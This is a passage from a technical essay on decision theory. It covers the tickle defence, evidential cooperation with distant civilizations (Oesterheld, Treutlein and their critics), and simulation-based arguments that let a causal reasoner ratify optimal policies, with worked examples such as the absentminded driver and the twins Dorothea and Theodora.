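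Some of its defenders welcome this result. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, traces the idea to the philosophers Ellery Eells and Richard Jeffrey. Eells argued that a common cause can influence a rational person's act only through their beliefs and desires. If they know their own beliefs and desires, which he called having a *metatickle*, their act therefore tells them nothing more about anything else the common cause affects. Jeffrey applied this to the prisoner's dilemma. A prisoner who knows which act he prefers at the end of his deliberation already knows nearly as much about the other prisoner as he will after acting, so an evidential reasoner in that position defects.

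Suppose that you and your twin share a temperament, which is equally likely to be cooperative or uncooperative, and that each of you independently acts on it 95% of the time. You will match with probability 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905, which is above 5/6, so an evidential reasoner who doesn't know their temperament cooperates. Now suppose you notice that you have the cooperative temperament. Your twin will cooperate with probability 0.95 whatever you do, so your expected payoff is 2.85 if you cooperate and 4.85 if you defect. Buresh reasoned in much this way when he took his inclination to cooperate a third of the time as evidence about the others and then defected.

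Even partial self-knowledge can have this effect. In Newcomb's problem, EDT recommends two-boxing only if self-knowledge reduces the dependence almost to zero, but in the standard prisoner's dilemma, EDT recommends defecting as soon as the dependence falls below two thirds.

The philosopher Brian Skyrms doubted that deliberation would get even that far. In his model, you become more inclined towards whichever act currently looks better, and the dependence shrinks as you become surer of what you will do. Suppose your probability of cooperating is p and the dependence is 4p(1 − p), which is 1 when you are completely undecided and 0 when you are certain. The dependence is two thirds when p is about 0.21 or 0.79, and in the standard prisoner's dilemma cooperating looks better between those values. If you start between them, p rises to 0.79. Above that, defecting looks better, so you remain inclined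 to cooperate but never become certain to.

Huttegger thinks that a sensible person wouldn't stop there, since their act would still be informative and they could learn more by thinking. In his model, the dependence continues to shrink even while the two acts look equally good. You may lean towards one-boxing at first, but you end up certain to take both boxes. The same reasoning leads to defection in the prisoner's dilemma. Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, extended Huttegger's model to unstable problems, in which each act looks worse the surer you are that you will choose it. He proved that, under a plausible account of the tickle, the model gives no settled answer to these problems. The prisoner's dilemma is not unstable, because once the dependence has gone, defection looks better however sure you are that you will defect.

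Huttegger accepts that self-knowledge sometimes fails to remove the dependence. He says you act with *integrity* if your choice depends only on your beliefs, your desires and a decision rule you endorse. If hidden factors also influence you, someone who knows about them may predict you better than you can predict yourself. In 1981, Lewis granted that the tickle defence works for a fully rational agent, but said decision theory should also advise people who can't quite tell how strong their own desires are.

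A twin may share your hidden factors without knowing anything about them. In the temperament example, self-knowledge removed the correlation because you and your twin departed from your temperament independently. But if you are exact copies in identical rooms, anything that makes you act out of character makes your twin do the same. You and your twin learn the same things about yourselves, and whatever you haven't learned is also the same in both of you. The probability of a match stays at 1 while you are undecided, so Huttegger's assumption that the dependence must fade looks implausible for exact copies.

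A similar point applies to less perfect twins who reason in the same way. Suppose you notice your cooperative temperament, conclude that your act is no longer evidence about your twin, and decide to defect. A twin who reasons as you do will notice the same temperament and decide to defect for the same reason. Susan's cancer doesn't depend on how she thinks about the tickle defence. Deliberation weakens the link between a choice like hers and its common cause, but here you and your partner share the deliberation too. To an evidential reasoner, a twin who shares only your temperament is therefore like Susan's condition, and defecting is the better choice once you know what that temperament is. A twin who shares your reasoning about what to do with that knowledge can still give you a reason to cooperate, and so can a stranger from an independent lineage who reasons in the same way.

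## Cooperation among distant civilizations

The fact that people on Earth reason alike seldom gives them much evidential reason to cooperate. You usually know a good deal about the people you deal with, so your own choice is little evidence of theirs. Most dealings also repeat, so partners can reward and punish each other causally. Oesterheld accepts both points. His 2017 paper considers the inhabitants of other parts of a very large universe, about whom you know almost nothing and whom no signal from here will ever reach. He called cooperation with them multiverse-wide superrationality, but later writers mostly call it *evidential cooperation in large worlds*, or ECL.

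### Oesterheld's proposal

The proposal combines two claims that many people accept separately: that similar reasoners have a reason to cooperate, and that the universe extends far beyond what we can observe and contains a great many civilizations. Space may be infinite, for example, or quantum mechanics may describe many branching worlds. Oesterheld uses "multiverse" for any such theory.

If both claims are true, some distant beings probably think about problems like this one much as you do, but have different values. In Oesterheld's example, you care only about reducing suffering, and you live where little suffering remains. With some effort you could reduce it a little further, which is worth 1 unit to you. The same effort could instead create a happy, inventive society, which is worth 100 units to distant agents who care about other things as well. One distant agent, who cares mostly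 about art, lives where nearly everything interesting already exists, but her world still has wars and loneliness, which she could relieve without setting her own projects back much. If she reasons as you do, your choice to create the society is evidence that she will relieve the suffering, though neither of you will ever learn what the other did.

The test is the same as for twins. If each civilization can give the other a benefit 100 times as large as what it gives up, a dependence above 0.01 between their choices is enough to justify cooperating.

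Oesterheld lists five conditions that the cooperators must meet. They must care about the state of the world, not only about their own acts or experiences. They must care about regions where other cooperators live. Others must be able to work out what they value, and they must have some power to help others in return. Finally, helping must leave everyone better off than if each had pursued only their own values. The second condition excludes many ordinary desires. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* gives the example of a distant agent who only wants to eat ice cream, which nothing we do here can help with.

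### How weak the dependence can be

In the donation game with 20 players, where you either give each of the others $2 or take $5 for yourself, an evidential reasoner needs a dependence of about 0.13 to cooperate. This threshold falls as the number of players rises, and with a million other players it is 5/2,000,000, or 0.0000025.

It falls because one player's cooperation pays $2 to everyone else, however many there are. Oesterheld's own calculation of what cooperation is worth doesn't assume this. In it, n agents always make the same choice and have unrelated goals. Each can produce b units of value for itself, or c units for each of k agents chosen at random. If everyone helps, each of the n helpers has a k/n chance of choosing you, so you should expect

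n × (k/n) × c = k × c.

Helping someone else's values is better than helping your own if k × c exceeds b. When k is 1, this is true whenever you can do more for their values than for yours.

The number of agents has cancelled out. If the dependence is d rather than 1, the condition becomes roughly d × k × c > b, so adding agents does not make up for a small d. Extra agents help only if each one's cooperation benefits many others. That is plausible when many agents share the same values, because relieving suffering in one place serves everyone who wants less suffering anywhere. If helping one distant agent did nothing for the others, as giving money to one player does nothing for the other players, a civilization could help only a few agents at a time, and a weak dependence would not be enough.

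Oesterheld expects most individual correlations to be weak or absent. He supposes that 99.99% of agents have no correlation with you, perhaps because they have never heard of superrationality. If a billion others are each 1% more likely to cooperate given that you do, you should still expect ten million more cooperators. It doesn't matter that many uncorrelated agents also benefit from your help.

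Oesterheld rejects the comparison to Pascal's mugging, in which a tiny chance of an enormous prize outweighs every other consideration, on the grounds that the prize here is nearly certain. If a box holds a million balls and each has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of being blue, you can be confident that the box contains quite a few blue balls, even though any given ball is probably not blue.

The reply depends on the chances being largely independent, as *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* acknowledges. In the donation game with a million others and a dependence of 0.0000025, your cooperation is evidence of about two and a half extra cooperators if their choices are separately linked to yours. But the same dependence could mean a 1 in 400,000 chance that all million choices are linked to yours, and otherwise none are. The expected payoff is the same, but in the second case you pay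 $5 for a very small chance of $2 million.

Some correlations could also be negative, so that your cooperating is evidence that others defect. Oesterheld asks you to suppose you believe that 0.1% of the agents who have considered the idea cooperate, and then learn that one of them, picked at random, does. You would probably raise your estimate, whereas a negative correlation would require you to lower it. Negative correlations are also limited mathematically. If A always does the opposite of B, and B always does the opposite of C, then A and C always act alike, so the three cannot all be opposites of one another. The covariance of two yes-or-no choices, which measures how far they vary together, is at most 1/4. The sum of an average agent's covariances with a million others can therefore reach 250,000, but it cannot fall below −1/4. Oesterheld takes this as some reason to assume that positive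 correlations dominate, though he notes that the conclusion depends on how likely you think each pattern is.

An infinite universe makes it hard to add up gains across copies of you. If infinitely many copies each gain $1, the total is infinite, and by ordinary arithmetic it is no larger if each gains $2. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* replies that infinite universes cause trouble for almost any view that adds up value, and that several leading proposals for solving the problem rank the $2 outcome higher.

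### Helping those who can never respond

Oesterheld's cooperators help agents who cannot help them, and his *donation ladder* shows why. Each person on a long list chooses whether to give $5 to the next person or take $2 for themselves. They all reason alike, and nobody knows their own position. The person you help can never repay you, but you probably have a predecessor, and your giving is evidence that your predecessor gives too. An evidential reasoner who is almost sure of having a predecessor gives if the dependence between their choices is above 0.4, because $5 × dependence then exceeds $2.

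If players know their positions, an evidential reasoner who is first on the list takes the $2 because they have no predecessor. The second player can foresee this and does the same, and so on down the list. A player who had committed to giving before learning their position would avoid this result.

Oesterheld gives a more extreme example. Luca believes that no classical computation can be conscious, so he doesn't care what happens in universes that a computer could simulate. Their inhabitants can still reason as he does, and some of them may care about his universe. He can further their values with little sacrifice, though they can never further his. Doing so is evidence that other agents, including some he cannot help, will further his values.

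This doesn't give Luca a reason to help everybody. A cooperator loses nothing by excluding agents who don't cooperate in this way, because doing so is evidence only that other cooperators exclude those agents too. A rule that also excludes some cooperators is riskier, since similar agents might adopt a rule that excludes Luca.

Deciding whom to help is harder when the evidence runs in only one direction. Suppose Alice's choice is evidence about Bob's, Bob's is evidence about Charlie's, and Charlie's is evidence about Alice's. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* tentatively concludes that Alice should help Charlie. If each person helps the one whose choice is evidence about their own, Alice's help to Charlie is evidence that Bob will help Alice. Helping Bob instead would be evidence that Bob will help Charlie, which does not benefit her.

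### Correlation and reciprocity

In *Three reasons to cooperate*, Christiano (2022) distinguishes two reasons to cooperate that people often lump together. In *correlation*, your decision is linked to the other player's decision, and in *reciprocity*, it is linked to the other player's belief about your decision. FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that you do, gives you a reciprocity-based reason to cooperate. Most of what people call acausal trade also relies on reciprocity, since two parties who cannot communicate model each other, and each cooperates only if its model shows that the other will. Oesterheld's cooperators, by contrast, don't need a model of any particular partner.

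In acausal trade, you want to know as much as possible about what your partner will do, but in evidential cooperation, your choice stops being evidence about your partner's once you know what they do. Distant superintelligences might already know so much about us that they would treat our choices as fixed facts. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* suggests that their own choices would then give them no evidence about ours, so they would lose their evidential reason to help us.

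Someone who relies on reputation can gain by pretending to cooperate, but a distant partner never sees what you do, so pretending gains you nothing. Oesterheld also warns that a half-hearted effort is evidence that others are making half-hearted efforts.

Christiano thinks reciprocity also requires players to reason about one another far better than people can today, though they need not literally simulate one another. One commenter replied that people are already fairly good at predicting which of their friends would cooperate. That may be true, but we know our friends and have never observed a distant civilization.

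### What Treutlein's model adds

In the donation game, you weigh the $5 you give up against what others might give you. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, shows that this is the wrong comparison when many other agents share your values. He sorts agents into types, each with its own values and circumstances. If each agent's contribution can simply be added up, the expected payoff to an agent of type t is

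u(t, t) + (n − 1) × Σ p(t′ | t) × u(t′, t).

Here n is the number of agents, and u(t′, t) is what an agent of type t′ does for the values of type t. The sum runs over all types, and p(t′ | t) is the probability that any particular other agent is of type t′, given that you are of type t.

The first term, what you do for your own values, is negligible when n is large, so the outcome depends almost entirely on what other agents do, including those of your own type. Joining a compromise is therefore worthwhile if the gain from other types exceeds what agents of your own type give up, with each weighted by how common you think those agents are.

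Treutlein illustrates this with two equally powerful types, whose members can each divide their resources between the two sets of values. In one version, the value produced is the square root of the resources spent, so the first units do the most good. Let p be the probability that another agent is of the other type. The best equal bargain then has the following effects:

| Probability that another agent has the other values | Share of resources each type spends on the other's values | Gain over pursuing only one's own values |
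|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 41% |
| 0.25 | 10% | 5% |
| 0.1 | 1% | 0.6% |

When p is small, the gain falls roughly with the square of p, because both the amount worth exchanging and the value of the exchange shrink. Treutlein calls this a "double decrease". If returns to resources diminish faster, as when value is the logarithm of resources, the gain falls more slowly.

Treutlein also shows that cooperation can be consistent with each agent's reasoning. A *dependency equilibrium* is a set of beliefs about everyone's acts under which each agent's act has the highest expected payoff, given that the agent performs it. Mutual cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma is one. He proves that any outcome that is better for everyone than an ordinary equilibrium is also a dependency equilibrium. Suitable beliefs would therefore support cooperation, but the proof does not show that agents will have them,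 and it allows many different compromises.

Treutlein suggests choosing among possible compromises with the Nash bargaining solution, which picks the outcome that maximizes the product of the parties' gains over what they would get without a deal. It is unclear what "without a deal" means here, since nobody is bargaining. A compromise can also be unstable, because some of its members might do better by forming a smaller group. If everyone outside such a group pursues their own values, sometimes no compromise is stable.

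### Do the agents you correlate with share your values?

Under Treutlein's weighting, it matters which agents your choice is evidence about. Suppose there are two sets of values, each held by half of all agents, and an agent can produce either 5 units for its own values or 10 for the other set. Your cooperating is evidence that agents with the other values each produce 10 units for yours, but also that agents who share your values each give up producing 5 units for them. In a large universe, cooperating is better only if your dependence with agents who hold the other values is more than half your dependence with agents who share yours. Adding more agents of both kinds doesn't change this.

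Recent critics think the condition probably fails. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, argues that agents are plausibly much more correlated with those who share their values than with those who don't. Buhler (2025), in *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio*, offers a possible explanation. Two agents who accept the same decision theory may still decide differently if they process evidence differently or have seen different evidence. A person may even react differently to the same fact depending on their mood or on who mentions it. Buhler wrote the piece in 2023 and posted it with a warning that he might no longer hold its views.

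Buhler compares this with the evolution of species. Two animals that look and behave alike usually have a common ancestor. He concludes that most agents who decide as you do share your origins and therefore roughly share your values. The rest have values too unpredictable for you to help them reliably.

Oesterheld had already answered a version of this objection in 2017. A decision theory is a method of pursuing goals, and agents with almost any goals can use the same one. He imagines twenty sadists playing a donation game in which the prize is time spent torturing someone. If they reason alike, each has the same evidential reason to cooperate as players who want money.

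This shows that similar reasoning and different values can occur together, but not how often they do. Buhler treats a correlation as either present or absent, and a weak correlation might persist despite many of the differences he describes. But those differences would presumably weaken your dependence with strangers more than with near-copies, and only the ratio between the two matters in the example above.

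Cooperation is also difficult because distant agents don't face the same choices as you. None of your options is labelled "cooperate", and one that looks neutral to you may look like defection to them. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* reports that unpublished work finds this problem serious enough to make evidential cooperation irrelevant. It answers that all these agents face the same general choice of whether to commit to doing their best for the combined values of everyone who cooperates. Finnveden's *Asymmetric ECL* similarly recommends general resolutions, such as being more inclined to help the values of agents you plausibly correlate with.

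A commenter objected that intending to cooperate doesn't make your future self do it. When an opportunity arises to help others at your own expense, you will have to decide again. That decision is evidence about agents facing a similar opportunity, but perhaps not about whether distant agents once made a general commitment. The reply therefore requires binding commitments, and it is unclear whether people can make them.

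Oesterheld has estimated that cooperating with distant civilizations is worth as much to his values as multiplying his own resources, and those of the agents who share his values and whom he strongly influences, by between 1.5 and 5. If the critics are right, the figure is close to 1. No observation could settle the matter, because nobody here will ever see what distant civilizations chose.

### Why the simulation argument does not reach these partners

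A causal reasoner can accept every premise about the size of the universe and still defect. In the donation game with a million others, cooperating costs $5 and has no effect on what they do. The simulation argument gives no reason to cooperate here, because these partners have never heard of you. They decide without simulating you, so no simulated choice of yours can affect theirs.

A very large universe might also contain exact duplicates of you in identical surroundings. As with the copies in identical rooms, not knowing which one you are gives you no causal reason to cooperate. Each duplicate's act affects only its own surroundings, so it doesn't change how distant agents treat your values.

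### If someone, somewhere, simulates you

One could reply that in a large enough universe, some civilization must be simulating you, so you should have some credence that you are the simulated instance, even if that civilization has never received a signal from Earth.

The simulation argument for cooperation depends on civilizations that simulate you to decide whether to help your values. A civilization might instead run a copy of you for entertainment or to study history. Unless its treatment of your values depends on what the copy does, the copy's cooperation has no effect that matters to you outside the simulation.

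Suppose that M simulations of this kind exist, along with R real instances of you, and that all of them want the same things done wherever they are. If you are one of the M, cooperating makes a simulator give $2 worth of help to your values. If you are one of the R, it costs $5. You are equally likely to be any instance, so a causal reasoner cooperates if

2M > 5R.

Relevant simulations (M) must outnumber real instances of you (R) by more than two and a half to one, so it isn't enough that one exists somewhere. If there is only one real you, three are enough. But a universe so large that someone runs exactly you by chance probably also contains many real duplicates of you. Doubling its size would double both M and R and leave your credence unchanged.

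Simulated copies of you might outnumber the originals, since an advanced civilization could run a great many simulations. But it is unclear why it would run simulations that reward a copy for being generous. The copy's generosity exists only inside the simulation and is of no use to the simulator, which benefits only if the real you promotes its values. Because the simulator has no causal influence over the real you, a causal reasoner in its position would gain nothing by rewarding the copy, unless it suspected that it was being simulated itself. Most of the relevant simulators would therefore have to be agents who already accept some non-causal reason to cooperate.

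If you think such simulators are common enough, the argument implies that you should do whatever they reward. They would most naturally reward help for their own values, which gives you no reason to help civilizations that cannot simulate you or have never considered it. Oesterheld's proposal does give you a reason to help those civilizations if they cooperate among themselves. Some simulators might instead reward copies for being generous to everyone. A causal reasoner would then do so, but only because the simulators wanted it. Others might reward something different, and you have no way to find out which kind is more common.

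### Commitments that reach later branches

Oesterheld allows one case where a causal reasoner has some reason to cooperate across worlds without simulation. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, the universe constantly splits into branches, each containing near-copies of you. A commitment you make today can therefore cause many future versions of you to cooperate, just as a commitment made before Omega copies you has that effect on the copies.

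Suppose a quantum event tomorrow will split you into two equally weighted branches, and you will care mostly about art in one and mostly about wildlife in the other. Each later self will care about what happens in both branches and will be able to produce either 1 unit for its own values or 3 for the other's. Neither can influence the other after the split, so if both are causal reasoners, each will produce 1 unit for its own values. If you commit today to helping the other branch's values, each will get 3. A causal reasoner who wants both later selves to get what they value should make that commitment.

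The bargain depends on both branches being real. If the event left you with one set of values in a single world, keeping the bargain would mean spending effort on values you didn't hold, with no other self to do the same for yours.

Oesterheld calls this a weaker version of his proposal, and it covers far fewer partners. Your later branches descend from you, so for a long time most will have values close to yours, and there will be less to gain from exchange. Your commitment can't affect a branch that split off before you made it, just as it can't affect the Monday twin, and it can't affect any civilization that evolved independently of ours.

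## Modelling a partner as if it ran simulations

Trait-readers, twins and distant civilizations run no copy of a causal reasoner, so the simulation argument gives it no reason to cooperate with them. Cooper and colleagues try to extend the argument to such partners. They suggest that a partner who runs no simulations may still respond to your way of choosing exactly as some simulator would. You could then hold the same self-locating beliefs about the real partner that you ought to have about that simulator, and apply CDT as usual. The aim is to find beliefs under which a causal reasoner is willing to follow the policy that does best overall.

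### Policies and responses

A policy assigns a probability to each available act. With two acts, your probability of cooperating, p, describes the whole policy. A *dependence function* F gives the partner's probability of cooperating for every p. For example, the 75% predictor simulates you half the time and otherwise fills the opaque box at random. If p is your probability of one-boxing, the predictor fills the box with probability F(p) = 0.25 + 0.5p. The graph of F is a straight line, and its slope, 0.5, is the dependence. For other partners the graph may curve.

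Cooper and colleagues use the word *dependant* for anything whose behaviour varies with your policy, including your own body. A decision problem then unfolds in four steps:

1. You settle on a policy.
2. Each dependant's function turns your policy into a policy for that dependant.
3. The problem passes through a series of places. At each place one dependant acts, choosing at random according to its policy and independently of all earlier choices.
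4. The series ends and you receive a payoff.

The framework doesn't specify why a dependant follows you, so the link could be a prediction or a resemblance. It also leaves out what you would see at each place. Suppose you and your twin wear differently coloured shoes. In the original simulation argument, you could look at your feet to find out which twin you are, and you would then lose your reason to cooperate. Cooper and colleagues therefore let you have some credence in being at a place that you could easily recognise as not your own.

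The *ex ante* expected payoff of a policy is the payoff you should expect from it before the situation arises, given that every dependant responds according to its function. The *ex ante optimal* policy is the one with the highest such payoff. This standard is evidential because it conditions the partner's behaviour on your policy, whether or not your policy causes that behaviour.

A causal reasoner who is already in the situation chooses an act, not a policy. For each place where it might be, it works out what a different act there alone would change, and weights the result by its credence that it is there. A policy is *ratifiable* if a causal reasoner who expects to follow it would not prefer to deviate from it. A ratifiable policy can therefore mix two acts only if they look equally good to the reasoner.

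### The result for exact copies

Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, had already solved the problem for an agent who acts several times and cannot tell the occasions apart. Their example is an absentminded driver who must take the second motorway exit to get home, which is worth 4. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0, and driving past both leads to a motel, worth 1. At an exit, he cannot tell which one it is or remember whether he has already passed one.

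Let q be his probability of driving on at any exit. He gets home with probability q(1 − q) and reaches the motel with probability q², so his expected payoff is 4q(1 − q) + q² = 4q − 3q². This is highest at q = 2/3, where it is 4/3.

Suppose he is at an exit and expects to follow this plan. He always reaches the first exit and reaches the second with probability 2/3, so thirding gives him a credence of 3/5 that he is at the first and 2/5 that he is at the second. Leaving has an expected value of 2/5 × 4 = 8/5. Driving on is worth 1 at the second exit and 2 at the first, because he will then follow his plan at the second. Its expected value is therefore 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 8/5. The two acts are equally good, so the plan is ratifiable.

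In this calculation, the driver holds fixed what he does at the other exit. If he instead assumed that his current decision applied at both exits, the only plan he would stick to would be leaving with probability 5/9, which is worth about 1.19. He must also use thirding to set his credences. A halfing rule gives him a credence of 2/3 that he is at the first exit, and he would then prefer driving on, with an expected payoff of 5/3, to leaving, with 4/3. Piccione and Rubinstein prove that the optimal plan is ratifiable in every problem of this kind, though they do not claim that holding the other occasions fixed is always the right way to reason.

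The reasoning behind this result also applies to everything that follows. Suppose you shift your policy very slightly. On each occasion there is now a tiny chance that you act differently, and the chance of doing so twice is so much smaller that you can ignore it. The change in your expected payoff is therefore a sum over places, where each term is the expected number of times you are at that place multiplied by the effect of changing one act there. Thirding makes your credences proportional to those expected numbers, so the causal reasoner compares acts using the same sum, divided by the total number of occasions. At the best policy no slight shift helps, so no single change of act looks better to the causal reasoner either.

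### The twin who decides twice

Cooper and colleagues ask how much of this still holds when the partner is not a copy. In their test case, identical twins Dorothea and Theodora have robbed a bank and face the standard prisoner's dilemma. Dorothea decides once. Theodora receives a drug that stops her forming memories, and her captors wake her twice to decide. If she defects on either awakening, she counts as having defected.

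The twins reason alike, so Dorothea regards her policy as evidence about Theodora's. She thinks that if she cooperates with probability p, Theodora will cooperate on each awakening with probability

F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³.

This is 1/6 when p is 0, 1/2 when p is 1/2, and 5/6 when p is 1. Theodora roughly follows her sister Dorothea in the middle of the range but never becomes as decided.

Dorothea's cooperation costs her 2, and Theodora's is worth 3 to her if it happens on both awakenings. Dorothea's ex ante expected payoff is therefore

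2 − 2p + 3F(p)².

Always defecting and always cooperating both give Dorothea about 2.08. Her best policy is to cooperate with probability 0.88, which gives about 2.19. This beats certain cooperation because Theodora's response flattens out as p approaches 1, so Dorothea can defect occasionally with little effect on how likely she thinks her sister is to cooperate.

Theodora doesn't simulate anyone, but a partner that does could have the same dependence function. On each awakening, this partner would run three copies of Dorothea, then make the majority's choice with probability 5/6 and the opposite choice with probability 1/6. The majority cooperates with probability 3p² − 2p³, so the partner cooperates with probability 1/6 + (2/3)(3p² − 2p³), which equals F(p).

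Dorothea can now reason as if this were how Theodora decides:

1. Two awakenings with three copies each make six copies, and there is one real Dorothea. By thirding, she has a credence of 6/7 that she is a copy and 1/7 that she is herself.
2. If she is a copy, her act matters only when the other two copies disagree, which has probability 2p(1 − p). It then moves the chance that Theodora cooperates on this awakening from 1/6 to 5/6. On average, cooperating raises that chance by (4/3)p(1 − p).
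3. Theodora must also cooperate on her other awakening, which she does with probability F(p). Both together are worth 3 to Dorothea, so a copy's cooperation is worth 4p(1 − p)F(p).
4. If she is herself, cooperating costs her 2.

The causal advantage of cooperating is therefore

(6/7) × 4p(1 − p)F(p) − (1/7) × 2.

The advantage of cooperating is zero when p is about 0.88, which is the best policy. A Dorothea who expects to follow this policy finds the two acts equally good, so it is ratifiable. The policy at about 0.36 is also ratifiable because the advantage is zero there too, but it is the worst policy, with an expected payoff of about 1.68. At p = 0 the advantage is negative, so always defecting is ratifiable as well.

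The details of the imagined poll are arbitrary. For example, Theodora might run four copies on each awakening and ignore one of them. Dorothea's credence that she is a copy would rise to 8/9, but a quarter of the time her act as a copy would have no effect. At every p, the advantage of cooperating would be 7/9 of what it was before, so the same policies would be ratifiable. Cooper and colleagues prove that this always happens when two different polls produce the same dependence function.

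### Which responses a poll can produce

Suppose a partner polls a fixed number of copies and has a rule for how likely it is to cooperate after each result. The probability of any particular result is a product of p's and (1 − p)'s, which the rule multiplies by a non-negative number. The dependence function and the partner's probability of defecting must therefore both be polynomials in p and 1 − p with non-negative coefficients. Cooper and colleagues prove the converse, that any dependence function for which both are such polynomials comes from some poll.

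Theodora's function has a minus sign when written in p alone, but it equals

(5/6)p³ + (5/2)p²(1 − p) + (1/2)p(1 − p)² + (1/6)(1 − p)³.

The coefficients give the rule. For example, exactly two of three copies cooperate with probability 3p²(1 − p), so dividing the coefficient 5/2 by 3 gives Theodora's chance of cooperating after that result, 5/6.

With two acts there is a simpler test. Unless it is constant, the polynomial must stay strictly between 0 and 1 whenever p does. The function 4p(1 − p) fails because it equals 1 when p is 1/2. A partner with this function is certain to defect if you are certain to cooperate or certain to defect, but is certain to cooperate if you toss a fair coin. To match this function, a polling partner would have to defect after every unanimous poll. But a poll of any size could be unanimous when p is 1/2, so the partner could not be certain to cooperate there.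 A function that only comes close to 1 passes the test but may need a large poll. For example, 3.9p(1 − p) peaks at 0.975, and a partner with that function would have to poll at least 39 copies.

The imagined partner samples your acts, which may seem odd, since a partner who had your code might read off p directly. Cooper and colleagues examined a version where an imagined copy's act makes the partner respond as if that act were your whole policy. They tested it on a problem where you can pay $1 for one of two boxes, and a predictor puts $3 in whichever box it expects you not to buy. If it expects you to buy neither, it puts the $3 in a random box, and if it expects you to randomise, it leaves both empty. The probability that it expects a given act is the fourth power of your chance of taking that act, as it would be if the predictor ran four copies of you and checked whether they all acted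 alike.

The best policy is to buy a box about 5% of the time and to favour one box by nearly four to one when buying. Suppose you favour box 1. If you are the real buyer, box 2 is more likely to hold the money. If you are the imagined copy, you want the predictor to expect box 2, so that it fills box 1. Either way you would prefer box 2 and abandon the best policy, whereas with sampled acts the best policy is ratifiable.

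### Partners no finite poll can imitate

In a second version of the story, Dorothea also receives a drug, which confuses her with probability 0.2 and makes her choose at random. If her policy is p, she actually cooperates with probability 0.8p + 0.1. She expects Theodora to cooperate on both awakenings with this same probability, and so to cooperate on each one with probability

F(p) = √(0.8p + 0.1).

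Her ex ante expected payoff is 2 − 2(0.8p + 0.1) + 3(0.8p + 0.1) = 2.1 + 0.8p, so her best policy is always to cooperate. But a square root isn't a polynomial, so no poll with a fixed number of copies can reproduce this response.

Cooper and colleagues offer two ways around this. One is to imagine that Theodora runs N copies on each awakening, finds the share that cooperated, and applies F to that share. If three out of four cooperate, she cooperates with probability √0.7, or about 0.84. As N grows, her overall response gets arbitrarily close to the true one. This works for any continuous dependence function, and the best policies in the approximate problems converge on the best policies in the real one.

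In Dorothea's case there are 2N imagined copies, so her credence that she is one of them approaches certainty as N grows. Each copy's influence shrinks at the same rate. A copy's cooperation raises the chance that Theodora cooperates on both awakenings by only about 0.4/N, which is worth 1.2/N. If Dorothea is herself, cooperating costs her 2 × 0.8 = 1.6, since the drug leaves her choice in force only 80% of the time. The causal advantage of cooperating is then roughly

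(2N × 1.2/N − 1.6)/(2N + 1) = 0.8/(2N + 1).

This is small but positive, so always cooperating is ratifiable, and with large enough polls nothing else is.

The other way is to build a small model that is right only near the policy you expect to follow. Suppose Dorothea expects always to cooperate. She can imagine that Theodora runs a single copy of her on each awakening, cooperates with probability 0.949 if the copy cooperates, and cooperates with probability 0.527 if it defects. At p = 0.99 the model and the true function both give 0.944. At p = 0 the model is badly wrong, giving 0.527 when the true figure is 0.316. This error doesn't matter for CDT, because a causal reasoner only considers what one different act would do, given the policy it expects to follow. If it expected to follow another policy, it would use another model.

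With one copy on each awakening, Dorothea has a credence of 2/3 that she is a copy and 1/3 that she is the real Dorothea. A copy's cooperation is worth 3 × 0.949 × (0.949 − 0.527) = 1.2, so the advantage of cooperating is 2/3 × 1.2 − 1/3 × 1.6, or about 0.27. Always cooperating is again ratifiable. A local model of this kind exists exactly when the dependence function is differentiable, meaning its graph has a definite slope at every point.

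### Dropping the imagined simulations

If only the slope matters, we don't need to imagine copies. Cooper and colleagues therefore define a rule for self-locating beliefs that uses the slope directly. They call it *Generalised Generalised Thirding* because it extends the general form of thirding that Piccione and Rubinstein used.

Ordinary thirding weights each place by how many times you should expect to be there. The new rule also multiplies by a weight for the dependant who acts there, which reflects how sensitive that dependant is to your policy. It then specifies what your act does at the place. Your cooperating makes the dependant cooperate with probability c, and your defecting makes it cooperate with probability d. The weight w and the probabilities c and d have to fit the dependence function at the policy you expect to follow:

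- **Slope:** w × (c − d) equals the slope of F at p.
- **Average:** pc + (1 − p)d equals F(p).

Many choices of w fit. A larger weight means you are more confident of being at the partner's place, and a smaller gap between c and d means your act does less there. If the partner's behaviour doesn't vary with your policy at all, you can set w to zero, which gives ordinary CDT.

For the square-root case, Cooper and colleagues give each of Theodora's awakenings a weight of 2 and Dorothea herself a weight of 0.8. Dorothea's credence that she is herself is 0.8/(0.8 + 2 × 2) = 1/6, and her credence that she is at one of Theodora's awakenings is 5/6. If she is herself, cooperating costs 2. If she is at an awakening, cooperating raises the chance that Theodora cooperates both times by 0.2, which is worth 0.6. The advantage of cooperating is

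5/6 × 0.6 − 1/6 × 2 = 1/6.

The result is the same at every p, so always cooperating is the only ratifiable policy.

The weight of 0.8 is slightly wrong. It satisfies the slope condition but not the average condition, because a Dorothea who means to cooperate for certain does so only 90% of the time. Giving her a weight of 1, with c at 0.9 and d at 0.1, satisfies both. Her credences become 1/5 and 4/5, and the advantage of cooperating becomes 0.16 instead of 0.167. Only the slope condition affects which act is better, so the correction doesn't change the conclusion.

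In the next table, Dorothea's own weight is 1, she expects to always cooperate, and the weight on each of Theodora's two awakenings varies. The total weight is the sum of these three weights.

| Weight on each awakening | Credence that she is at one of them | Causal advantage of cooperating | Advantage × total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/9 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.27 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.8 |
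| 10 | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.8 |

The weight can't be below 4/9, because d would have to be negative. A weight of 1 reproduces the local model with one copy per awakening, and a weight of N gives the same beliefs as a poll of N copies whenever such a poll exists. The weights don't have to be whole numbers, and for some dependence functions they can be smaller than the number of copies any poll would need.

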